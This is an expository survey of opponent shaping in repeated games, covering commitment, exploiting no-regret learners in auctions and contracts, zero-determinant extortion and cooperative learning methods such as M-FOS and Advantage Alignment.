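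Suppose the follower in Conitzer's game sees 25 rounds of the leader's play. If she plays Up half the time, he sees mostly Ups in half of all samples and chooses Left. She then averages 1.5, less than the 2 she would get by always playing Down. If she plays Up only 30% of the time, he sees mostly Ups in fewer than 2% of samples, so she averages about 2.27 and he averages 0.69. Compared with a perfectly visible commitment at the limit of 50%, she loses about 0.23 and he gains about 0.19. He gets part of the surplus because she has to play Up less often to make her commitment clear from a limited sample, but he still gets less than the 1 he would have without any commitment.

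Muthukumar and Sahai prove that this fragility can persist however many moves the follower sees. In games where the leader has two actions, if the best commitment is a mix and the leader's payoff jumps at that point, her average payoff stays below the ideal by an amount that never shrinks to zero. Moving the mix away from that point recovers most of the loss. The two simulated random security games, in which a defender guards one of five targets and an attacker chooses which to attack. The ideal commitment did far worse on average than the adjusted one, whose loss shrank roughly in proportion to 1/√N for N observations.

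There are two exceptions. The first is a commitment to a single action, which looks the same in every sample. The second is a zero-sum game, where the leader has already prepared for the response that is worst for her, so a follower who misreads her can only help her. In one of Muthukumar and Sahai's zero-sum examples, a follower who sees a single move raises the leader's average payoff from 0.5 to 0.75. Each of the five matrix games falls under one of these exceptions.

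Muthukumar and Sahai assume, however, that the follower is certain the leader is committed. Doubt about this can matter even when she commits to a single action. In the stag hunt, the follower joins the leader only if he puts the chance that she will keep her commitment above 2/3, but in chicken he swerves if he puts it above just 1%. A leader therefore needs much less credibility to take a point from the follower in chicken than to give him two in the stag hunt.

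### People leading learning programs

*Rage Against the Machines* (Dürsch, Kolb and colleagues, 2008), which Schipper co-wrote, tested whether people teach in practice, as in his theory of strategic teaching from the first section. More than 600 people played a Cournot duopoly for 40 rounds against a computer. They knew their opponent was a program, but not which of five learning rules it followed. The market was the one above with money and output on a larger scale, so each firm earns 1,296 per round at the Nash equilibrium, while a leader earns 1,458 and her follower 729.

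| Program | Rule |
|---|---|
| Best response | Produces the best response to the person's last quantity |
| Fictitious play | Produces the best response to the frequencies of all the person's past quantities |
| Imitation | Repeats whichever of the two quantities earned more in the last round |
| Reinforcement learning | Chooses quantities more often if they, or quantities close to them, have earned more |
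| Trial and error | Keeps raising or lowering its quantity while profits rise, and turns back when they fall |

The researchers added random noise to every rule except reinforcement learning, which is random already. People often tried to influence the programs, and they earned substantially more than every program except imitation. They quickly learned to earn more than best response and trial and error, usually by producing the leader's quantity. The highest profits were possible against reinforcement learning, but these depended heavily on luck.

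The imitation program resisted shaping because it copies the firm that earned more instead of choosing the output that would earn it the most. As long as the price is above cost, the firm that produces more earns more. If a person produces the leader's 54 units while the program produces 27, the program switches to 54 in the next round, the price falls to cost, and both firms earn nothing. Dürsch and colleagues report that imitation did better on average than its human opponents, and that profits in these matches were very low or even negative. Imitation protects a learner from earning less than the shaper, but the learner may earn less than the 729 it would get as an obedient follower. Buyers gain the most, because the firms end up selling at cost.

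Participants also produced more aggressively against programs than people did against each other in a similar experiment. This raised their profits against best response and fictitious play, which cut output when a rival produces a lot, but lowered them against imitation.

Most of the participants played online, where their only reward was a place on a public list of high scores. The researchers therefore tested a smaller group in a laboratory in Bonn and paid them about 10 euros each for half an hour. They found some systematic differences between the two groups, which they traced to the incentives.

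Leading was not the most that people achieved against the simplest programs. Some found plans that earned them even more than a leader's profit.

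## Can a shaper earn more than a committed leader, and who pays for the difference?

A shaper can earn more than a committed leader by flooding the market every third round if its rival is a program that best-responds to the shaper's last quantity. In the last section's two-firm market, if production costs nothing, the price is 1 minus total output and cannot fall below zero. The shaper repeatedly produces 1, then 0.6, then 0.4. Because the program reacts one round late, it produces 0.3, then 0, then 0.2. In the first round the price is zero, so neither firm earns anything. In the second the shaper earns 0.24 and the program earns nothing. In the third the shaper earns 0.16 and the program earns 0.08.

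She averages 0.133 a round, compared with 0.125 for a leader, and the program averages 0.027, compared with 0.063 for a follower. It loses about four times what she gains. But the program is a poor learner. Always producing 0.25 would have earned it 0.042 a round, so its regret grows by 0.015 a round for as long as the cycle lasts. A no-regret learner's regret can't keep growing at a steady rate, so she would need a different kind of plan to beat the leader's payoff against one.

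### The leader's payoff as a floor

As the first section explained, a shaper can earn close to the Stackelberg value V from any no-regret learner by adjusting the leader's strategy slightly, so that the reply she wants is strictly best for him. The size of the adjustment matters. In Conitzer's game, where V is 2.5, playing Up 49% of the time makes Right better for the learner than Left by only 0.02. Over 10,000 rounds, a learner who uses multiplicative weights with a well-chosen step size has a regret of at most about 59 in this game, so he could play Left in up to 2,900 rounds. She loses 2 points in each of them, which lowers her guaranteed average to 1.90. If she plays Up 40% of the time, the margin is 0.2, he can play Left in at most 290 rounds, and her guaranteed average is 2.34. Over a million rounds, 49% is the better choice. If the learner has a weakly dominated action, which Deng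 and colleagues rule out, there may be no such margin.

### Learners who cap the shaper at that value

Whether she can get more than V depends on how he learns. A learner is *mean-based* if he hardly ever plays an action whose total payoff so far trails another action's by a wide margin. Formally, whenever the gap exceeds γT, he plays the trailing action with probability at most γ, where γ shrinks to zero as T grows. Multiplicative weights is mean-based. With a step size of 0.01, an action that trails by 1,000 points is about 22,000 times less likely to be played than the leading one.

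A *no-swap-regret* learner meets a stricter standard than the no-regret learner. His swap regret is

$$\mathrm{Reg}_{\mathrm{swap}} = \max_{\pi} \sum_{t=1}^{T} \left( r_{\pi(i_t),t} - r_{i_t,t} \right),$$

where π can be any rule that replaces each action with another (or with itself). To compute it, take all the rounds in which he played one action, find the single action that would have done best in those rounds, and repeat for each of his other actions. Ordinary regret allows only one replacement for the whole game. In 2005 Avrim Blum and Yishay Mansour showed how to turn any no-regret algorithm into a no-swap-regret one.

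Deng and colleagues prove that a shaper's total against a no-swap-regret learner is at most VT + o(T). We can group the rounds by the learner's action and average the shaper's play within each group. If his action were clearly worse than some alternative against that average, he would have swap regret proportional to the group's size. So, apart from o(T) rounds, each group pairs a strategy of hers with a best response of his, and V is by definition the most she can earn from any such pair.

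The cap also holds for every no-regret learner with only two actions. The possible swaps are to always play the first action, always play the second, or exchange the two. The regret for exchanging them is the sum of the other two regrets, so if those are small, swap regret is small too. The cap therefore applies to all five matrix games from the first section when a no-regret learner chooses between the two moves in every round. The trained shapers that beat it in the prisoner's dilemma did not face learners of that kind.

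### A game where changing course beats commitment

With three actions, the cap can fail, as in the following game from Deng and colleagues, where the shaper chooses the row. Where the table has 0.01, they use a small number that shrinks as the game gets longer.

| | Left | Mid | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Top** | 0, 0.01 | −2, −1 | −2, 0 |
| **Bottom** | 0, −1 | −2, 1 | 2, 0 |

The shaper wants to reach Bottom–Right. But if she commits to Bottom more than half the time, the learner's best response is Mid, and she loses 2. If she plays Bottom half the time or less, none of his three replies gives her more than 0 on average. The Stackelberg value is therefore 0, and she can get it by always playing Top, to which he replies Left.

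Suppose instead that she plays Top for 5,000 rounds and then Bottom for 5,000, and that the learner always plays the action with the highest total payoff so far. A mean-based learner does nearly the same in a long enough game.

| Rounds | Shaper | Learner | Learner's totals at the end (Left, Mid, Right) | Shaper earns | Learner earns |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–5,000 | Top | Left | +50, −5,000, 0 | 0 | +50 |
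| 5,001–5,050 | Bottom | Left | 0, −4,950, 0 | 0 | −50 |
| 5,051–10,000 | Bottom | Right | −4,950, 0, 0 | +9,900 | 0 |

Mid is the best reply throughout the second half, but it starts that half 5,000 points behind and catches up only in the last round. The shaper averages 0.99 a round, and her average would approach 1 if the number in the top left cell were smaller.

The learner earns 0 in total. Always playing Mid or always playing Right would also have earned 0, and always playing Left would have lost 4,950, so his ordinary regret is 0. His swap regret is 4,950, because Mid would have earned him 1 more in every round he played Right. That averages almost half a point per round, and the average does not shrink in a longer game.

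Compared with committing to Top, she gains 0.99 a round and he loses 0.01, so nearly all of her gain is newly created surplus, and she keeps all of that surplus. The 4,950 points he missed are a poor measure of what she took from him, because a learner who reliably switched to Mid would never have had the chance to earn them. Against such a learner, she would have done better to stay with Top, leaving him 0.01 a round, than to play those 5,000 rounds of Bottom.

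### Selling to a learning buyer

When there is something to sell, the same kind of plan can take almost everything from the learner. *Selling to a No-Regret Buyer* (Braverman, Mao and colleagues, 2017) considers a seller who offers one item per round to a single buyer. In its example, chance sets the item's value to the buyer afresh each round. Half the time it is worth 1/4 to him, and otherwise it is equally likely to be worth 1/2 or 1. If he always got the item, he would receive an average value of 1/2 per round. The seller can earn at most 1/4 per round from a fixed price.

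Now the seller lets him bid either 0, which wins nothing, or 1, which always wins. Winning is free for the first T/2 rounds and costs 1 after that. A mean-based buyer who keeps separate totals for each value behaves like this:

- When the item is worth 1, he always buys, since he never pays more than it is worth.
- When it is worth 1/2, he builds up credit with the bid of 1 at a rate of 1/2 a round and uses it up at the same rate, so he keeps overpaying until the end.
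- When it is worth 1/4, he gains 1/4 a round and then loses 3/4, and he stops buying after 2T/3 rounds.

The seller earns 1/3 a round. Whether this leaves the buyer worse off depends on which fixed price is the baseline, because three fixed prices each earn the seller 1/4.

| Method | Seller | Buyer | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed price of 1/4 | 0.250 | 0.250 | 0.500 |
| Fixed price of 1/2 | 0.250 | 0.125 | 0.375 |
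| Fixed price of 1 | 0.250 | 0 | 0.250 |
| Free for half the time, then 1 | 0.333 | 0.125 | 0.458 |
| Falling price, buyer never bids above his value | 0.292 | 0.167 | 0.458 |
| Best auction against a mean-based buyer | almost 0.500 | almost 0 | almost 0.500 |

For the last row, Braverman and colleagues add more possible bids and time the free and expensive periods so that the buyer wins every round but ends with almost no surplus, whatever his values are. Compared with a fixed price of 1/4, this only transfers a quarter of a point from the buyer to the seller. Compared with a price of 1, the seller's whole gain is new surplus, and the buyer is no worse off because he had no surplus at that price. In *Selling to Multiple No-Regret Buyers*, Cai, Weinberg and colleagues (2023) designed an auction that does the same to several mean-based buyers at once.

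The trick works only on a buyer who will bid more than the item is worth to him. Against a buyer who never does, the seller's best method is a minimum bid that falls over time. In the example, a bid of 1/2 always wins, and a bid of 1/4 wins only after the first third of the game. After that, the buyer keeps bidding 1/2 whenever the item is worth 1, even though 1/4 would win, because 1/2 still has the higher total payoff. Braverman and colleagues left open whether a buyer can ever gain when a seller exploits his learning rule. In this example he ends up with 0.167, more than he would get at a fixed price of 1/2 or 1 but less than at 1/4.

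They also designed a learning rule that protects the buyer. In the first auction, he would have done better when the item was worth 1/2 if he had stopped buying, as he did when it was worth 1/4. A buyer who has no regret about failing to copy his own behaviour at lower values limits the seller to what the best fixed price would earn.

### Hiring a learning worker

Employment leaves more room for both sides to gain. *Contracting with a Learning Agent* (Guruganesh, Kolumbus et al., 2024) studies an employer who sees whether a project succeeds but not how hard the worker tried. Each success is worth 1 to her, and she pays him a share of it. In the paper's example, idling costs the worker nothing and always fails, moderate effort costs him 1/6 and succeeds half the time, and full effort costs him 1/2 and always succeeds. A fixed share of just over 1/3 gets her moderate effort and just over 2/3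 gets her full effort, and either way she keeps about 1/3 a round on average.

If she pays just over 2/3 for the first half of the rounds and then nothing, he works at full effort for that half. His totals for full and moderate effort are then almost equal, at about T/12 each. Without pay, full effort loses him 1/2 a round and moderate effort only 1/6, so he switches to moderate effort and continues until his total for it falls to zero in the last round. Guruganesh and colleagues call this a free-fall contract. She averages 5/12 a round and he averages 0, which is 1/6 less than he gets under the higher fixed share and the same as he gets under the lower one.

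With different numbers, the worker gains. Suppose that idling succeeds 25% of the time, moderate effort costs him 0.06 and succeeds 40% of the time, and full effort costs him 0.54 and always succeeds. The employer must give him a share of 0.4 to get moderate effort, which leaves her 0.24, or a share of 0.8 to get full effort, which leaves her 0.20. Her best fixed contract is to pay nothing and let him idle, which earns her 0.25. But if she pays a share of 0.8 for half the rounds and then nothing, she earns 0.2 per round in the first half and 0.4 in the second.

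| Example | Contract | Employer | Worker | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Idling always fails | Fixed share of 1/3 | 0.333 | 0 | 0.333 |
| | Fixed share of 2/3 | 0.333 | 0.167 | 0.500 |
| | 2/3 for half the time, then nothing | 0.417 | 0 | 0.417 |
| Idling succeeds 25% of the time | Nothing | 0.250 | 0 | 0.250 |
| | 0.8 for half the time, then nothing | 0.300 | 0.100 | 0.400 |

The worker loses by overworking in the second half, but he gains more than that in the first. The employer is willing to pay him well at first because she expects to recover some of the cost later. A no-swap-regret worker would stop working as soon as the pay stopped, so the employer would never offer him the good contract, and he would get 0.

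Guruganesh and colleagues prove that free-fall contracts are the best possible against mean-based workers when a project can only succeed or fail, and that the employer can compute them efficiently. They also prove that in a range of problems, employer and worker can both gain by an unbounded factor compared with the best fixed contract, and that this still holds after small changes to the numbers. The worker loses in many other problems.

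The employer has to know when the game will end. In the first example, if the game stops halfway, she has earned only the usual 1/3, and if it runs past T, the worker's credit is gone and he idles. If she knows only that the length lies between some minimum and a large enough multiple of it, no plan guarantees that she will beat the best fixed contract by more than a tiny margin at every length in that range.

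### When a stronger guarantee lowers the learner's payoff

So a worker who learns too well to be exploited can miss a good offer. Brown, Schneider and Vodrahalli (2023), in *Is Learning in Games Good for the Learners?*, find that something similar can happen between two learners. In one of their games, the row player faces a no-swap-regret learner.

| | Left | Middle | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Top** | 0, 2 | 0, 1 | 2, 1 |
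| **Centre** | 0, 0 | 0, 2 | 1, 1 |
| **Bottom** | 0, 0 | 1, 0 | 1, 2 |

If the first player also has no swap regret, she averages 0. If she has only no ordinary regret, she averages between 0 and 1, so the weaker guarantee never costs her anything. She reaches 1 when play settles into these proportions:

| Share of rounds | Moves | Payoffs |
|---|---|---|
| 1/3 | Top, Right | 2, 1 |
| 1/6 | Bottom, Right | 1, 2 |
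| 1/3 | Centre, Middle | 0, 2 |
| 1/6 | Bottom, Middle | 1, 0 |

Always playing Top or always playing Bottom would also earn her 1, so she has no ordinary regret. But she has swap regret, because Bottom would earn her 1 more whenever she plays Centre. If she made that switch, the second player would move from Middle to Right, she would then prefer Top, and he would move to Left, where she earns nothing. Her gain is partly at his expense, since he averages 4/3 here and would get 2 at Top–Left.

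Reaching the full 1 takes luck or coordination. Brown and colleagues show that for any such pattern, there are two algorithms that converge to it when they play each other and keep their guarantees against everyone else. Each follows an agreed schedule and falls back on ordinary learning if the other departs from it too often. The same construction gives the highest payoff a shaper could get from any no-regret learner. In one four-by-four game, that payoff is 8/5, compared with a Stackelberg value of 4/3. But the learner must be designed for this, and in some games a shaper cannot exceed the Stackelberg value against any mean-based learner, even though the ceiling is higher.

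Brown and colleagues prove that when two no-swap-regret learners play each other in almost every game without an equilibrium in fixed choices, at least one of them would earn more by committing to the leader's strategy. Zero-sum games are an exception. "Almost every" means that the result holds with probability 1 after small random changes to the payoffs.

### How hard it is to find the best plan

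In the examples so far, the shaper needed only one well-timed change of course. In general, she has to steer all the learner's totals at once, and no efficient method can always come close to the best plan unless P = NP. Su and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis derive this from the problem of finding a large set of points in a network, no two of them directly linked. Unless P = NP, no efficient method can even distinguish networks with a large set of this kind from networks where the largest is 128 times smaller.

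The proof turns each network into a game in which the shaper can *activate* and then *harvest* each point. After a setup phase, activating a point raises the learner's total for a matching action until he starts to play it. He then earns 1 a round and she earns nothing. When she harvests, she earns 1 a round and he loses 1, until his total is back at zero. If she has activated two linked points, an alarm action has a higher total than either matching action, so he plays it instead and her income stops. A plan that earns a lot therefore reveals a large set of unlinked points. In the plans the proof uses, the learner ends with about nothing, like the buyer and the worker in the first examples.

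An earlier proof by Assos, Dagan and Rajaraman covered multiplicative weights and shapers who could not randomize. The new proof covers any fixed deterministic mean-based rule whose γ shrinks fast enough, and it holds even if the shaper can randomize in every round. Both proofs construct worst-case games in which the number of actions grows with the number of rounds, so they do not rule out efficient planning in small games or in special classes such as success-or-failure contracts.

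The shaper's task also becomes harder if she does not know the learner's payoffs and must find the leader's strategy from his replies. Brown and colleagues describe a family of games where the number of rounds this takes grows exponentially with her number of actions against one mean-based learner, but only polynomially against any no-swap-regret learner. The mean-based learner weighs all past play, so each new move she tests has to outweigh everything she played before.

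## Does shaping in a prisoner's dilemma leave the learner better off?

The shapers in the last section gained by changing strategy at the right moment. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma, a shaper can gain with one fixed strategy, as long as her next move depends on what the learner has just done. Such a strategy can leave the learner better off than mutual defection would, though his share of the gain may be small. A shaper who keeps switching strategies can leave a slow learner worse off.

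### Why cooperation can pay

Suppose the payoffs are again 5, 3, 1 and 0, and the shaper plays tit-for-tat. If the learner defects once and then goes back to cooperating, he gets 5 and then 0 instead of 3 and 3. If he keeps defecting, he gets 5 once and 1 in every later round, instead of 3 each time. So he does best to cooperate throughout if a point in the next round is worth more than two thirds of a point now. For Lu and colleagues' learners, it was worth 0.96 of a point. The payoff of a naive learner whose strategy can respond to the previous round therefore rises as he cooperates more, provided the shaper reliably copies his moves.

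Tit-for-tat splits the gain evenly, but other conditional strategies do not have to.

### Extortion

Press and Dyson (2012), in *Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma contains strategies that dominate any evolutionary opponent*, showed that a shaper who remembers only the previous round can fix the ratio in which the two players share the gain, whatever the learner does. Let p₁, p₂, p₃ and p₄ be the shaper's probabilities of cooperating after a round in which both players cooperated, only the shaper did, only the learner did, and neither did. Let v₁ to v₄ be the shares of rounds with each of these outcomes over a long game.

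1. She cooperates in a share v₁ + v₂ of the rounds.
2. Every round except the first follows another round, so this share also equals p₁v₁ + p₂v₂ + p₃v₃ + p₄v₄, apart from a difference that vanishes as the game gets longer.
3. Subtracting one from the other gives (p₁ − 1)v₁ + (p₂ − 1)v₂ + p₃v₃ + p₄v₄ = 0.
4. She now chooses her probabilities so that the number in front of each v equals φ[(S − P) − χ(L − P)], where S and L are her payoff and his for that result, P is the payoff for mutual defection, and φ and χ are constants of her choice.
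5. The sum in step 3 then becomes φ times the same expression with average payoffs in place of S and L. Since the sum is zero,

$$s_S - P = \chi\,(s_L - P),$$

where s_S and s_L are the average payoffs of shaper and learner.

The number χ is the *extortion factor*. At a factor of 3, the shaper earns three points above the mutual defection payoff for every one the learner earns above it. The constant φ must be small enough to keep all four probabilities between 0 and 1. The relation holds whatever strategy the learner uses, so a longer memory doesn't help him change it. Press and Dyson derived this relation by setting a determinant to zero, so they called the whole family *zero-determinant strategies*.

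With a factor of 3 and φ = 1/26, she cooperates with probability 11/13 after mutual cooperation, 1/2 after she alone cooperated, 7/26 after he alone did, and never after mutual defection. If he always defects, she soon does too and both get 1. If he cooperates at random half the time, he averages 1.52 and she averages 2.56. If he always cooperates, he averages 1.91 and she averages 3.73. Both average the most when he always cooperates.

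| Extortion factor | Rounds in which the shaper cooperates | Shaper | Learner | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (tit-for-tat) | 100% | 3.00 | 3.00 | 6.00 |
| 3 | 64% | 3.73 | 1.91 | 5.64 |
| 5 | 53% | 3.94 | 1.59 | 5.53 |
| Limit for very large factors | 33% | 4.33 | 1.00 | 5.33 |

Compared with mutual defection, an extortion factor of 3 gives the shaper a gain of 2.73 (dS) and the learner a gain of 0.91 (dL), so the shaper takes three quarters of the total gain of 3.64 (dW). Compared with mutual cooperation, the shaper gains 0.73, the learner loses 1.09 and the total falls by 0.36. Mutual defection is the better baseline for judging the effect of shaping because it is the usual result for two naive learners. But the learner would have done much better with a partner who played tit-for-tat.

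Press and Dyson tested whether a learner who follows the gradient of his own payoff would reach full cooperation. They set the shaper's extortion factor to 5 and tried many ways of weighting the learner's steps. Every run ended with payoffs of about 3.94 for the shaper and 1.59 for the learner, but they did not prove that this always happens.

A shaper can also use the family to fix the learner's payoff. If her four cooperation probabilities are 2/3, 0, 2/3 and 1/3, he averages exactly 2 however he plays. A naive learner then has no payoff gradient to follow. Press and Dyson suggest that she could slowly raise or lower this fixed payoff depending on his recent behaviour, and so train him to do almost anything. She can't fix her own payoff in the same way.

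### Generosity

A *generous* strategy enforces a similar line, but measured from the payoff for mutual cooperation instead of mutual defection. Stewart and Plotkin (2013), in *From extortion to generosity, evolution in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, define the generous player as falling further below that payoff than her partner does whenever the two stop cooperating. With the payoffs used here and a shortfall three times her partner's, one such strategy always cooperates if the partner cooperated in the previous round, and cooperates with probability 2/11 after being exploited and 4/11 after mutual defection.

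| Shaper's strategy | Learner always cooperates (shaper, learner) | Learner always defects (shaper, learner) | Learner's gain from cooperating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extortion, factor 3 | 3.73, 1.91 | 1.00, 1.00 | 0.91 |
| Tit-for-tat | 3.00, 3.00 | 1.00, 1.00 | 2.00 |
| Generosity, factor 3 | 3.00, 3.00 | 0.69, 2.23 | 0.77 |

The generous shaper leaves the learner better off than he would be under mutual defection, even if he never cooperates, and in that case part of his gain comes out of her payoff. Her strategy gives him slightly less reason to cooperate than extortion does, so extortion earns her more against a learner who reliably maximises his payoff.

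The result reverses when strategies spread through a population by imitation. When two extorters meet, each demands a multiple of the other's surplus. Both demands can be met only if both surpluses are zero, so both players end up with the payoff for mutual defection. Two generous players get the payoff for mutual cooperation. Stewart and Plotkin simulated populations whose members copy more successful strategies, in a version of the game where a cooperating player gives up a fixed amount and the partner receives a larger one. Except in very small populations, the players spent more than 100 times as long near the most robust generous strategies as chance would predict. These strategies are only moderately generous. In a population of 100, other strategies can replace a generous one if its player loses more than about twice what the partner loses when cooperation breaks down.

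Extortion may help a population become cooperative. *Adaptive Dynamics of Extortion and Compliance* (Hilbe, Nowak and Traulsen, 2013) found that extorters do well in a population of two, where beating the only rival is enough, but give way to more cooperative strategies in larger populations. Removing extorters from the simulation nevertheless lowered average payoffs at every population size, because extorters, unlike defectors, give their partners a reason to cooperate.

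### How a learner ends up below mutual defection

A fixed extortion strategy cannot push any learner's average below 1, the payoff for mutual defection in this game. The strategy enforces a linear relation between the two players' payoffs, under which the shaper averages less than 1 whenever the learner does. Their total would then be less than 2, which is lower than the total in any cell of the matrix. But the naive learner facing M-FOS averaged −2.14 in a game where mutual defection pays −2, so that loss must come from changes in the shaper's strategy.

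Suppose the payoffs are 5, 3, 1 and 0, a shaper spends half her time extorting with a factor of 3 and half defecting, and the learner cooperates throughout. He averages 1.91 while she extorts and 0 while she defects, or 0.95 overall. She averages 4.36, slightly above 4.33, the upper limit for any fixed extortion strategy. A learner who best-responded at once would defect as soon as she did, so she would average only 1 while defecting. A naive learner moves towards defection only in small steps, so she can go back to rewarding cooperation before he has moved far, much as M-FOS does.

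With the payoffs 0, −1, −2 and −3 used for M-FOS and SHAPER, a shaper can average at most −0.5 without pushing the learner below −2. SHAPER averaged −0.1, so the learner must have received less than the −2 it could guarantee itself. When Lu and colleagues gave the learner time to find its best response to M-FOS's next strategy, M-FOS came close to a fixed extortion strategy, and the two players' payoffs fell near a straight line that favoured M-FOS. Lu and colleagues believe M-FOS was the first learning algorithm to find extortion without having it specified in advance.

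### When both players are shapers

Two M-FOS agents averaged −1.01 each in this prisoner's dilemma, and two LOLA agents averaged −1.09 each, close to the −1 each would get from mutual cooperation. Each LOLA agent wrongly assumes that the other is a naive learner. Lu and colleagues trained M-FOS first against naive learners and then gradually replaced them with copies of M-FOS, because training two copies from scratch is unstable and the result depends heavily on their starting points. By the end, the M-FOS agents mostly played tit-for-tat.

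| Match | Scores | Gain over two naive learners |
|---|---|---|
| M-FOS and M-FOS | −1.01, −1.01 | +0.97, +0.97 |
| LOLA and LOLA | −1.09, −1.09 | +0.89, +0.89 |
| M-FOS (genetic algorithm) and LOLA | −0.73, −2.09 | +1.25, −0.11 |
| M-FOS (PPO) and LOLA | −1.03, −1.02 | +0.95, +0.96 |

A shaper can itself be exploited. The version of M-FOS that Lu and colleagues trained with a genetic algorithm pushed LOLA's payoff below what mutual defection would give, while the version they trained with PPO cooperated with LOLA almost perfectly. The paper's main results give the exploitative match, but judging M-FOS in general by that match would be too harsh, because the outcome depended on the training algorithm.

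The judgement also depends on the baseline. Compared with two naive learners, the exploitative match raises the total payoff by 1.14 and lowers LOLA's by only 0.11. Compared with two LOLA agents, it lowers the total by 0.64, with LOLA losing 1.00 and M-FOS gaining 0.36.

In the Coin Game, two M-FOS agents scored 20.56 each, while two ordinary PPO learners scored 4.25 each. An M-FOS agent scored higher when it played against a PPO learner, at 44.26, but their combined score was only 19.64, less than half the M-FOS pair's 41.12.

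### People facing extortion

Press and Dyson's learner cares only about his own payoff and doesn't suspect that the shaper might change her strategy. If he does suspect it, he can refuse to cooperate in the hope of better terms. With an extortion factor of 3, he loses 0.91 a round for as long as he refuses, and she loses 2.73. Refusing is pointless if she has fixed her strategy and stopped paying attention.

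*Extortion subdues human players but is finally punished in the prisoner's dilemma* (Hilbe, Röhl and Milinski, 2014) reports an experiment in which sixty biology students in Kiel and Hamburg each played 60 rounds against a computer program, with payoffs of €0.50, €0.30, €0.10 and €0. The instructions did not mention that the partner was a program or how long the game would last. Each program played either extortion or generosity, with a factor of 3 or 1.5.

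In theory, a student who always cooperated with the stronger extorter would earn about €0.19 a round, and the program would earn €0.37. In practice, the program averaged €0.192, and the students' total earnings, minus a €10 show-up fee, work out to about €0.13 a round. Compared with mutual defection, students gained about €0.03 a round and the program gained €0.09. Both sides earned more with the more generous of the two generous programs, where students averaged about €0.28 and the program €0.237. Together, the two generous programs earned over 18% more than the two extorters.

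Students cooperated in 34.2% of rounds with the extorters and 67.7% with the generous programs. In the last ten rounds, a third of the students facing an extorter never cooperated, compared with one in thirty of those facing a generous program. Both sides earned less when students cooperated less. Against the stronger extorter, a 10% drop in a student's cooperation was associated with a loss of €0.029 a round for the program and €0.011 for the student.

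The researchers conclude that the students were willing to give up money to resist unfair treatment. The monetary incentive to cooperate was about equal across treatments, and more than half of the participants reported afterwards that equality had affected their decisions. But much of the data also fits a simpler explanation, that many students were mostly returning the program's last move. Students cooperated 81.1% of the time after the program had cooperated and 22.0% of the time otherwise. The extorters opened with defection and never cooperated after mutual defection, which gave such students few chances to start cooperating. Under either explanation, people did not give in to extortion as Press and Dyson's learner does.

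Human extorters have had mixed results too. In *Extortion strategies resist disciplining when higher competitiveness is rewarded with extra gain* (2019), partners punished extortion by defecting, but the extorters did not become more cooperative. They earned less from the game itself than generous players in another treatment, and extortion paid only once the researchers added a €10 bonus. D'Arcangelo, Andreozzi and Faillo found in *Human players manage to extort more than the mutual cooperation payoff* (2021) that people try to extort, but succeed only in games where extortion is part of a Nash equilibrium. In other games, their attempts destroyed cooperation.

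Power makes extortion easier. *Asymmetric Power Boosts Extortion in an Economic Experiment* (2016) classified 13 of 29 players in a stronger position as extorters. The extorters averaged 27.1 cents and their partners 16.1, while both sides averaged 22.1 when the stronger player did not extort. This comparison measures the learner's loss against what learners earned with a fairer partner in the same position, which is a stricter test than comparing it with the payoff from mutual defection.

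### Advantage Alignment

Extortion also gets harder in larger groups. *Zero-Determinant Strategies in Iterated Public Goods Game* (2015) studies a game in which any number of players can contribute to a common pot that grows before they share it. It finds that an extorter is more likely to face an upper limit on the extortion factor when there are more players. Recent work on larger dilemmas has mostly looked for methods that reach and sustain cooperation.

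Duque, Aghajohari and colleagues (2024), in *Advantage Alignment Algorithms*, start from the assumption that the other player chooses an action more often the more it expects to earn from it. An action's *advantage* is how much more an agent expects to earn from it than from its usual play in the same situation. Ordinary reinforcement learning makes an action more likely if its advantage is positive. Advantage Alignment replaces the shaper's advantage in round t with

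$$A^{*}_t = A^{S}_t + \beta\gamma\left(\sum_{k<t}\gamma^{\,t-k}A^{S}_k\right)A^{L}_t,$$

where A^S and A^L are the shaper's and the other player's advantages, γ is the value of a point one round later, and β sets the weight of the shaping term. The sum in brackets is positive if the game has recently gone well for the shaper.

Suppose β is 1, γ is 0.9, and cooperating now has an advantage of −1 for the shaper and +3 for the other player. If the shaper's advantage in the previous round was +2, and earlier rounds are ignored, the discounted sum of its past advantages is 0.9 × 2 = 1.8. The new advantage is −1 + 0.9 × 1.8 × 3 = 3.86, so training makes cooperation more likely. If the previous advantage was −2, the new advantage is −5.86 and training makes cooperation less likely. The shaper therefore learns to reward a partner after good rounds and punish it after bad ones. Unlike LOLA, this rule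 doesn't require calculating how the other player's next learning step will change.

In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, the trained agents played something close to tit-for-tat. In a Coin Game where the penalty for losing a coin is 3 points instead of 2, they cooperated with copies of themselves and with a player that always cooperates, and a player that always defects could not exploit them. M-FOS and SHAPER, by contrast, took everything they could from a learner that had come to cooperate. But the opponents in this test had fixed strategies, so it doesn't show how the agents change other players' behavior.

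*Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models* applies the method to language models and includes a test against a learner. One of its three games is a negotiation over hats, books and balls, in which each player values each type of item at 1 or 10 points per item. Both players state how many of each they want, and if they ask for more of a type than there are, they split it in proportion to their requests. Suppose there are ten hats and ten books, one player values hats at 10 and books at 1, and the other has the opposite values. If each asks only for its favourite, both get 100. If both ask for everything, both get 55. If one asks for everything and the other only for its favourite, the first gets 105 and the second gets 50, so the game is a prisoner's dilemma.

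Several open models started out fairly cooperative, but ordinary reinforcement learning drove them to the greedy payoffs in all three games. OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-120B, run with little reasoning, cooperated so readily that greedy agents could learn to exploit it. The models trained with Advantage Alignment earned higher joint payoffs. When the researchers froze one of them and trained an ordinary learner against it, the learner could not exploit it and moved towards cooperation that benefited both. The learner's gain therefore came from a fixed conditional strategy, like tit-for-tat against a naive learner, and not from a shaper tracking its progress. Training with Advantage Alignment required access to both players' rewards, which an agent facing a stranger would not have.

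Duque, Ciuca and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Sustainable Investment Policies Informed by Opponent Shaping*, applied Advantage Alignment to InvestESG, a simulation in which five companies and three investors decide over 100 years how much to spend on limiting climate damage. The original simulation was barely a dilemma, with a price of anarchy close to 1, so they made each dollar of climate spending 70 times as effective. In the modified simulation, agents trained with Advantage Alignment ended with more total wealth than agents trained with PPO, including PPO agents that received a bonus for climate-friendly investment. Capital was also spread more evenly across companies.

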